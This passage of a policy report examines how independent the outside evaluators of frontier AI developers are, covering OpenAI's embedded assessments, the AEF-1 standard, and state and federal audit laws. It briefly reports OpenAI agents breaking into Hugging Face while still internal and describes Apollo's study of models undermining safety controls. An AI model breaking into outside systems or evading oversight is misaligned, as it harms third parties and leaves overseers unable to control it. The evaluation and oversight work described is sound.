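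| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests missed | Covers one training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to help find and fix faults | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

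METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining safety controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, adds that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.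 That is better for readers than the clause OpenAI published in 2025, which set no such limit on its reasons for refusing approval.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

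Apollo also can't publish everything it is told in these interviews. For example, if an engineer says that OpenAI's monitoring was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish it independently, perhaps by finding a gap in the monitoring logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

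An attestation rule can prevent mistakes, because an engineer may misremember the weekend or not know that a second monitor was running. But when Apollo can't find other evidence for a claim that embarrasses OpenAI, OpenAI itself judges the claim, and it also has a say in which other evidence Apollo can see. Readers will learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but they may not learn whether it was a trivial detail or a weekend without monitoring.

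Transluce has described its terms in the most useful detail. It is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

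The committee will receive the full findings, including those on internal-only models. This is a sensible safeguard, since the committee has authority over OpenAI and will see what the public can't. But some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still internal systems, and the public has an interest in whether such systems are safe. The public will have to trust the committee to act on anything alarming.

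### The argument over "employee-like access"

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

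On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. The next day, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight. In November, Apollo accepted narrower terms and called them a first step. It probably still thought it needed the access it had argued for, but these may have been the best terms it could get.

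Mother Jones argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say over so much of what the assessors examine, and could not give each assessor different terms. Mother Jones also disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. thezvi welcomed the agreements as a start but pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei made such checks a central part of the job when he proposed embedded evaluators in September.

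OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI says it aims to balance that access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments.

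OpenAI has a better case than its critics acknowledge. Employees who can read sensitive material usually can't publish it, so an evaluator with similar access and a right to publish would have more freedom than they do. OpenAI's Slack also presumably contains private conversations and business plans unrelated to safety.

But OpenAI can already redact confidential information from the reports, so the risk of publication doesn't justify hiding that information from the assessors too. OpenAI needs another reason to do that, such as the danger that someone steals an assessor's files. Making assessors work on site with OpenAI's devices already reduces that danger.

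Some of the sharpest criticism came from the three safety employees OpenAI fired in October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, said they were fired because of their communication with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the firings were for breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this description and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

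The two accounts may describe the same conduct. An employee could send an evaluator a document because it bears on safety, and OpenAI could consider that a breach of policy. To decide who was right, an outsider would need to know what the employees shared, what the policies said and whether OpenAI had enforced them in similar cases.

All three former employees also criticised the November agreements. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them much more. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. The three have personal reasons to be angry with OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its own access supports their main point.

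The dismissals could affect the assessments even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who knows about a safety problem but isn't on the approved list may hesitate to contact Apollo because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI. If the employee says nothing, Apollo can't report that anything is missing.

### What a relying party would need

An insurer deciding whether to cover a hospital that uses one of OpenAI's models might read an outside evaluation of the model. It would first want to know who paid for the evaluation and in what form. Transluce explained this in a few sentences. A developer whose contracts make the terms confidential could easily let every evaluator publish the same information.

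The insurer would also need to know what the evaluator asked for and didn't get. Finding no sign of deception is much less reassuring if the developer refused access to the logs where deception would have appeared. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, so a developer can evidently admit such limits without much harm.

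Even a well-scoped report goes out of date. A six-week assessment that ends in January can't cover a model that the developer trains in March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Until that is normal, the insurer should check which versions of the model the evaluator tested, and when.

Edits are harder to spot than redactions. Readers can see that a paragraph has been blacked out, but they can't tell if "serious weakness" became "area for improvement" after the developer's review. Evaluators could state whether the developer asked for changes to their conclusions or wording, and which changes they accepted. OpenAI did something similar when outside experts reviewed its safety tests for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It published which of their recommendations it had adopted and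 explained why it had rejected the others.

None of this would help the insurer with an unpublished evaluation. Suppose outside evaluators complete ten evaluations of a developer's models and three are alarming. If the developer blocks two of the alarming reports, the public sees eight reports, only one of them alarming. Each of the eight could be accurate and open about its funding, scope and edits, and the insurer would still think that one in eight evaluations was alarming, when the true rate was three in ten.

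Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they know the results. A developer could do the same by listing each outside evaluation when commissioning it, with the evaluator's name, the risk under study and the date the report is due. An insurer could then see that a report on cyberattacks was due in March and ask why it never appeared. The list could leave out the model's name if developers worry that an entry would reveal an unreleased model.

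## What do the voluntary standards ask evaluators to disclose?

An insurer that wants to know who paid for an evaluation, or what the developer removed from the report, must rely mostly on what the evaluator chooses to disclose. NPR reported in September 2026 that outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules. The closest equivalent is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a voluntary standard.

Evaluators wrote AEF-1 themselves. SecureBio, a member of the Forum, co-developed the standard and has adopted it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff also contributed. Transluce's invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, says the Forum planned to release a new standard at its public launch in San Diego. It made sense for evaluators to write the first version, because few others know what an evaluator needs from a developer, but it also meant they decided which of their own ties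 to disclose.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what it lets evaluators disclose

AEF-1 treats a developer's control of an evaluator more strictly than other conflicts of interest. Under section 2.2, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Under section 2.4, the evaluator may have conflicts of interest but must clearly disclose any that are relevant to the evaluation. A checklist near the end of the document restates these rules as questions for the evaluator to answer.

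If OpenAI owned 60% of an evaluator that tested OpenAI's models, the evaluator would presumably fail section 2.2 even if it disclosed the stake. If OpenAI owned 3%, the evaluator could probably do the work as long as it disclosed the stake. Section 2.4 also covers any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.

The checklist asks whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider [usually the developer] or its direct competitors". This question is in section 2.4, so a "Yes" is apparently a warning to readers and doesn't disqualify the evaluator.

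SecureBio has explained how it meets the standard on payment and editorial control, though other members of the Forum might meet it differently. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without funding, and every public report discloses which arrangement applied. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot redact unfavourable findings. SecureBio also tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

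AEF-1 is less strict than the researchers' public letter of September 2026, which would exclude an evaluator that has significant other business with a frontier AI company. Under AEF-1, Accenture could evaluate Anthropic while promoting Anthropic's tools, because Anthropic doesn't control Accenture. Accenture would only have to disclose the other business.

Evaluators complete the checklist themselves, and SecureBio's explanation of how it meets the standard doesn't mention any outside body that checks its answers. A false answer could still be risky for the evaluator, because a former employee or a journalist might disprove it in light of the written record. But readers have no easy way to discover a tie that the evaluator left out.

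AEF-1 can also help evaluators bargain. If a developer offers a contract that keeps the fee confidential, as OpenAI's sample clause does, a small evaluator that has adopted AEF-1 can object that the standard requires disclosure. Epoch AI had no such standard to cite when it agreed to keep OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret. The objection will be less effective if the developer can easily hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted AEF-1.

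SecureBio's current work for Anthropic shows how hard it is to hold to such principles. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluators can publicly challenge.
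- In the third, they have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in the second tier.

METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first. SecureBio's principles bar a developer from redacting bad news, but a developer with the right to approve a report could withhold approval instead. Anthropic may have agreed to withhold approval only when needed to protect confidential information, though readers can't know without seeing the agreement.

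### METR's job-talks disclosure

One of the evaluators on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman uses this as his first example of a loophole in the standard.

METR's answer was correct, because someone discussing a job with Anthropic doesn't yet work there. But the talks create much the same conflict of interest as a job, and an applicant may even be more eager to please the company than an employee.

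METR disclosed the job talks in a section on process in its own report, which was Bak-Coleman's source. METR therefore seems to have met the general duty in section 2.4, even though the checklist has no question about job talks. But an insurer comparing the checklists from 20 evaluations will see only the "No" and won't learn about the talks without reading the full report.

Another of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI among other developers. The report credits Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI to join METR, for work on evaluations and infrastructure. His earlier job doesn't appear on the report's AEF-1 checklist, and METR didn't have to include it because the checklist covers only simultaneous work.

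Bak-Coleman also cites the case of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about mental health. His work for OpenAI is public, but a reader of the Transluce report might not think to look for it.

None of these ties shows that anyone softened a finding. A former employee may feel loyal to a developer or may have left because he disapproved of it. Readers can't adjust for possible bias in either direction if they don't know about the tie, and adding a line about such ties to a checklist would take little effort.

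### How METR decides what to disclose

METR's own conflict-of-interest policy goes further than the checklist. On its website, METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and to disclosing in its reports any that it hasn't mitigated. It counts something as a conflict if a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less, which is the test Bak-Coleman borrowed in his first essay.

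Suppose a METR researcher's sister worked for Anthropic. A reasonable outsider might not care if she sold software, but would probably trust the result less if she ran the training that METR was assessing. In that case, METR could give the work to someone else or, if nobody else had the right skills, keep the researcher on the project and disclose the relationship.

The policy has two weaknesses. First, METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think of colleagues they know and probably trust, so they may underestimate the outsider's concern. Second, the policy imagines an outsider who knows every detail, but real readers can't correct METR if it wrongly decides that a friendship is trivial and leaves it out. METR could reduce this risk by letting someone outside the organisation review borderline cases in confidence.

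The policy also doesn't clearly cover conflicts that are only partly mitigated. If METR has a second researcher check the first one's work, it might consider the conflict mitigated and not mention it, though some readers would still want to know.

METR does publish some information that helps readers judge its independence. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluations and shows whether each was a partnership with the developer. Twelve were partnerships. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need the developers' cooperation.

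### Testing Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AEF-1 also covers access, methods and redactions. His stronger complaint is that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI and about a third are self-citations, although medical researchers have dealt with conflicts of interest for decades.

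Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in the AEF-1 checklist with an invented founder who gives his sister his shares in an AI company and leaves the company to start an evaluator. Their father, an investor in the AI company, funds the evaluator through his charity. During an evaluation of the company, the sister offers the founder a job there with a large raise and new shares. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

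The general duty in section 2.4 would still apply, and an honest evaluator would presumably disclose all of them. But specific questions matter most when an evaluator is tempted to leave something out. The founder could persuade himself that his sister's shares aren't "relevant", but if the checklist asked whether any close relative owned shares in the developer, he would have to disclose them or lie.

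#### Past and future jobs

Academic journals usually ask about competing interests from the past few years. *PNAS*, a general science journal, considers those from the 48 months before submission relevant. Many medical journals use the International Committee's disclosure form, which covers most financial ties from the previous 36 months. A researcher who left a developer in January 2026 would have to disclose that job on the medical form until January 2029 and at *PNAS* until January 2030, but she could answer "No" to AEF-1's employment question the day after she left.

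A look-back period of either length would cover recent jobs like Cunningham's, but not talks about a future job. The checklist would need a separate question for those. The *Nature* journals, for example, ask authors to declare anticipated employment as well as recent and present employment.

The professional code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires more than disclosure. An auditor who is considering a job with a client must tell the audit firm and stop working on that client's audit until the matter is settled.

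Such a rule could hurt METR, because it recruits people who might otherwise work for developers. According to elizabethbarnes, METR needs their expertise because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they train their models. Many of METR's staff probably hear from developers' recruiters. If METR had to remove everyone who answered a recruiter's email, it would lose good people for trivial reasons and encourage the rest to hide their emails. The rule could instead apply from the first interview or discussion of pay.

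#### Competitors as owners

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 mentions control by the developer but not by its competitors. If Anthropic owned 60% of an evaluator, the evaluator could therefore assess OpenAI under AEF-1 as long as it disclosed the stake. Hardly anyone would consider that assessment independent, since Anthropic would gain from a harsh report. AEF-1 already includes competitors in its question about employment, and adding them to section 2.2 would fix this problem.

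A ban on every small stake would be excessive. Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire probably gives it little influence over Goodfire's work at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points to a compromise that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use for their treatment guidelines. They count an expert's tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, so the expert can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could let a researcher with ties to a competitor run tests but not decide on the conclusions.

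#### Family and friends

Bak-Coleman is right that the specific questions would not reveal the hypothetical founder's gift to his sister. Friendship is harder to handle, because almost everyone in a field this small knows someone at a developer. If evaluators had to answer a checklist question about every friend, nearly every report would contain a "Yes", and readers would soon ignore it. Asking about close relatives, partners and housemates would be more useful. METR has already disclosed close personal relationships with developers' staff, so evaluators can disclose such ties and still do their work.

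#### Future access

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address a developer's power to reward an evaluator with future access. It is true that no rule on evaluators can force a developer to invite them back, but an evaluator could disclose what it is asking for while it does the work.

For example, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after SecureBio's current review for the company. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from pleasing Anthropic, though it may well ignore this when it writes its findings. Readers can take this incentive into account because Anthropic made the possibility public.

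METR was in a similar position during its own assessment. It examined Anthropic's data from mid-August to late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. METR therefore received a large benefit from the company it was still assessing. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the assessment had begun well before the embedded work and was separate from it. The new access evidently didn't stop METR from publishing its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report.

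METR will need developers' cooperation repeatedly. Its November 2025 plan was to assess each company's risks periodically and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. A company that disliked one assessment could decline the next, which would make the industry report incomplete.

Continuing access also has benefits. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public information that Anthropic had shared for an earlier review. An evaluator working with Anthropic for the first time wouldn't have had that information. METR disclosed that it had used the information and described the process in an appendix.

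#### Donors' shares

Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters most for evaluators that refuse developers' money and rely on donations instead. But an evaluator may not know what its donors own, especially if a charity pools gifts from many people before passing the money on.

A narrower rule might work. An evaluator could ask any donor who provides more than 10% of its budget whether they hold a significant stake in a developer, and publish the answer or the refusal. A donor who gives $5,000 could stay private. If the donor is a charity, the evaluator could ask the same question about the charity's largest contributors.

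People involved with AEF-1 responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to the standard, which led to his second. Neither the Forum nor METR appears to have published a reply to it. The Forum could accept most of his points without changing how its members work, since METR and SecureBio already disclose more than the specific questions require.

### Stricter proposals

*Audit Cards* (2025) is a template for reporting the context of an AI evaluation, with headings for conflicts of interest, compensation and incentive structures, and how the evaluator was selected. An evaluator that knew it was the developer's third choice, after two others had asked for more time, could say so under the last heading. "Incentive structures" is also broad enough to cover a promise of better access later. But the template is voluntary, so an evaluator could leave out any of this or answer vaguely.

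*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes both disclosure and limits on conduct, including public registers, cooling-off periods, limits on the other services an auditor can sell to a client, and disclosure of the terms when the client pays. A public register of evaluators' ties would let readers find past jobs and consulting more easily, without researching everyone named in a report, and see ties that had built up over several evaluations.

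A cooling-off period would address job talks more directly. If an evaluator couldn't join Anthropic until a year after assessing it, Anthropic would have less reason to offer a job during the assessment, and the evaluator would have less reason to hope for one. But a year is a long time in AI, and some talented people would skip evaluation work if it delayed a better-paid job. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also cautions against strict exclusions and would not bar everyone who has ever had ties to a developer.

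The table compares AEF-1 with the other rules and proposals.

| Tie or restriction | AEF-1, or a member's way of meeting it | A different rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator | Not allowed, under section 2.2 | The September 2026 letter would also bar ownership or governance by any frontier AI company |
| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | Allowed if the evaluator discloses it, under section 2.4 | US heart associations: experts with ties to a competitor can discuss but not vote |
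| Staff currently work for the developer or a competitor | Specific question on the checklist | *Frontier AI Auditing*: a gap between such jobs |
| Staff used to work for the developer | No specific question | *PNAS*: disclose for 48 months; medical editors' form: 36 months |
| Staff are discussing a job with the developer | No specific question; METR disclosed it elsewhere in its report | US accountants must leave the audit |
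| The developer pays | SecureBio discloses funding in every public report and refuses payment that depends on results | *Frontier AI Auditing*: disclose the terms; *Audit Cards*: describe the incentives |
| The evaluator sells the developer other services | General duty to disclose relevant conflicts | *Frontier AI Auditing*: limit those services |
| A sibling owns shares in the developer | No specific question, on Bak-Coleman's reading | METR: disclose if a reasonable outsider would trust the report materially less |
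| The developer redacts the report | SecureBio states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions | Reuters on Anthropic's upper two tiers: evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |

The rules in the right-hand column come from different settings, so the strictest isn't always the best for AI. A medical journal loses nothing by asking an author for a longer disclosure, but an evaluator that removes one of its few experts in model training over a conflict of interest may produce a worse report.

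### What developers and governments mean by independence

In guidance summarizing its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of AI developers, lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits of third-party assessment. An evaluator has this independence if it chooses its own tests and interprets the results itself, even if it owns shares in the developer. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, so it isn't surprising that they want a second method of testing more than they want an evaluator with no ties to them.

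In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and any conflicts, Reuters reported. It also said that assessors should control their findings while developers protect sensitive information. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends ways to design evaluations that measure a model's abilities and safeguards accurately. A well-designed test leaves less room for biased judgment, but readers can't tell from the design who paid for it.

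One restriction under discussion could make evaluators more dependent on the developers that pay them. Reuters reported that developers worried embedded evaluators might take secrets to a rival, and that possible safeguards included barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with one paid contract instead of several would lose all of its income from developers if that contract ended.

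Governments have also begun to write guidance for outside evaluators. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The document covers automated evaluations, in which software runs the tests and usually scores the answers. UK AISI describes it as the network's first best-practice guidance and expects it to make evaluations easier to compare.

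Shared rules for running and reporting tests can indirectly help with conflicts of interest, because they let a second evaluator repeat the first one's test. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a second evaluator repeats the test and gets 80%. Readers would then have a reason to ask about the first evaluator's ties to the developer, even if it had disclosed none. This works less well for reviews of internal documents or staff interviews, because the second evaluator would need the developer's permission to see the same evidence.

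## What do laws and government agreements require?

Unlike a voluntary standard, a law can make independence a condition of doing the work, but few laws do so yet. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and its rules on the auditor's ties to the developer are short. California has more detailed rules on auditors' ties but doesn't require frontier developers to have an audit. The European Union's most specific rules cover the auditors of large online platforms, such as social networks and search engines. Nearly all of these laws let the company under review choose and pay the evaluator.

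### What California and New York ask developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must each publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how much third-party evaluators were involved.

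A developer could presumably comply by writing that an outside evaluator spent four days testing the model for biological risk. It doesn't have to say whether it paid the evaluator or what other business they do together. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Leaving out a fee probably wouldn't count as a misleading statement of that kind.

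New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. A developer that breaks it can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also finds no equivalent requirement in the other two states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the earlier laws generally rely on developers to assess and describe their own risks. Rules for evaluators would therefore serve little purpose in those laws.

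### The annual audit in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The law requires developers above the same $500 million threshold to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, but doesn't have to test the model. If a developer's framework promises a test for biological risk before each release, the auditor would check that the developer ran it. A developer that promised only an easy test could still pass, although the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

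The Act bans the hire if either side has "a financial interest in the other party". It sets no minimum, so even a tiny shareholding seems to count. For example, if Anthropic still owns its small stake in Goodfire, it couldn't hire Goodfire for this audit, whereas AEF-1 would only require Goodfire to disclose the stake. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might or might not include the money Accenture earns by promoting Anthropic's tools. It's also unclear whether free tokens count. The ban probably doesn't cover shares owned by an auditor's donors, because the donors are neither the auditor nor the developer.

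The developer may pay the auditor, but the audit's results can't affect whether it makes any payment or how much it pays. The words "any payment" could cover a developer that rewards a lenient audit by overpaying for next year's monitoring, though someone would still have to prove that the overpayment was tied to the audit's results.

The audit report must name everyone who worked on it, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. If an auditor were discussing a job with the developer, the report would have to disclose it. The Act doesn't clearly require the firm to disclose its fee or its other business with the developer, so readers might learn that an auditor's sister works for the developer but not how much the firm earns from it.

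The developer must publish the report, with a summary of the findings, within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It can't redact a finding just for being embarrassing. But the developer makes the initial decision about what counts as a trade secret, and the copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

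The auditor has a right to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. This right protects the auditor's access during the audit, but the developer can still hire a different auditor every year without giving a reason.

If a developer skips the audit or hires an auditor the Act forbids, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor.

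### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about evaluators. The first requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state from 1 January 2029 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer follows SB 53 would probably count, but SecureBio's assessment of Astra probably wouldn't, because it measured what the model could do. The law may therefore not cover most of the outside evaluations in system cards.

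Registered auditors must follow four rules on ties:

- An auditor can't take the work if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that could reasonably impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit isn't enough on its own to break this rule.
- It can't evaluate anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- Nobody working on the audit can seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client until their part in it is over.
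- The auditor can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

If METR's study had been a covered audit, the third rule would have applied to the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. But an auditor could still finish an audit on Friday and accept a job with the client on Monday. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months. The final version restricts hiring less in a field with few experts, but it also gives a developer more room to hint at a job.

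Readers will learn little about an auditor's ties from the register. It will list auditors' contact details, certifications, services and procedures, but the law doesn't require it to include their owners, clients or fees. The auditor must explain the limits of its work, including any material gaps in its access, but only in a report to the client. An insurer that wanted to see that explanation would have to ask the developer for it.

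The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general, after giving it notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or object. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors can't punish employees who do. That protection matters because an employee may be the only person who knows about a hidden tie. Licensed accountants follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

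### Designated verifiers

The other California law, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems. The law is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designation.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and whether its operations and management are independent of the company it assesses. The company can pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", but the IVO can't accept terms that tie payment to the results. The market-rate condition could help prevent abuses of bundling. A firm isn't charging a market rate if it sells a $350,000 evaluation for $20,000 to win a monitoring contract, or if it charges $2 million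 for a week of work. The state could write this into its criteria, but it would need to find out what evaluations normally cost, and firms in this field rarely publish their prices.

After its first year, a designated IVO must report each year to the state and the legislature on changes in its funding that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets, so the public might not see the funding amounts. When the state writes its rules for suspending or ending a designation, it must consider, among other grounds, conflicts that impair independence.

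The law doesn't require developers to use an IVO, but it gives them one reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system that met the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive. A favourable audit could therefore help a developer a lot in court, which also makes it more tempting to look for a lenient auditor.

### The White House Accord and bills in Congress

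On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) described it as voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still called it voluntary on 4 December.

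In the AI accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That auditor or evaluator will assess whether the company's safety controls work as intended and report to an independent committee of the company's board. The quoted clauses don't define "independent", restrict payment or require publication. The accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. OpenAI says its embedded assessments, including Goodfire's, support its commitments under the accord.

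Congress could replace this arrangement with a binding one. Several proposals from 2026 would require outside review:

- The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released in June, would require audits of the largest developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
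- The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits. It has the support of one company it would regulate, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, gives its number as H.R. 9925.
- Anthropic's own draft bill would have evaluators register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each large developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says they would have to tell the department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours.
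- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

The last two would reduce developers' influence more than an audit requirement would. An evaluator with a legal duty to report to the government could reveal the worst findings without the developer's permission. The NSA wouldn't need the developer's fee or goodwill, since the bill would give it a right to see the model. But relying parties might learn little from an intelligence agency's review.

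None of this is close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September, including one that would require outside audits. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects Democrats to press for frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

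A federal law could also weaken Illinois's audit requirement before audits begin. Anthropic's draft of such a law would override some state laws on outside evaluation. Illinois already lets developers follow a federal rule instead of its own Act, but only if the federal rule requires an independent audit that is at least about as strict. A federal law that overrides state laws wouldn't have to meet that condition.

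### The European Union's rules on AI

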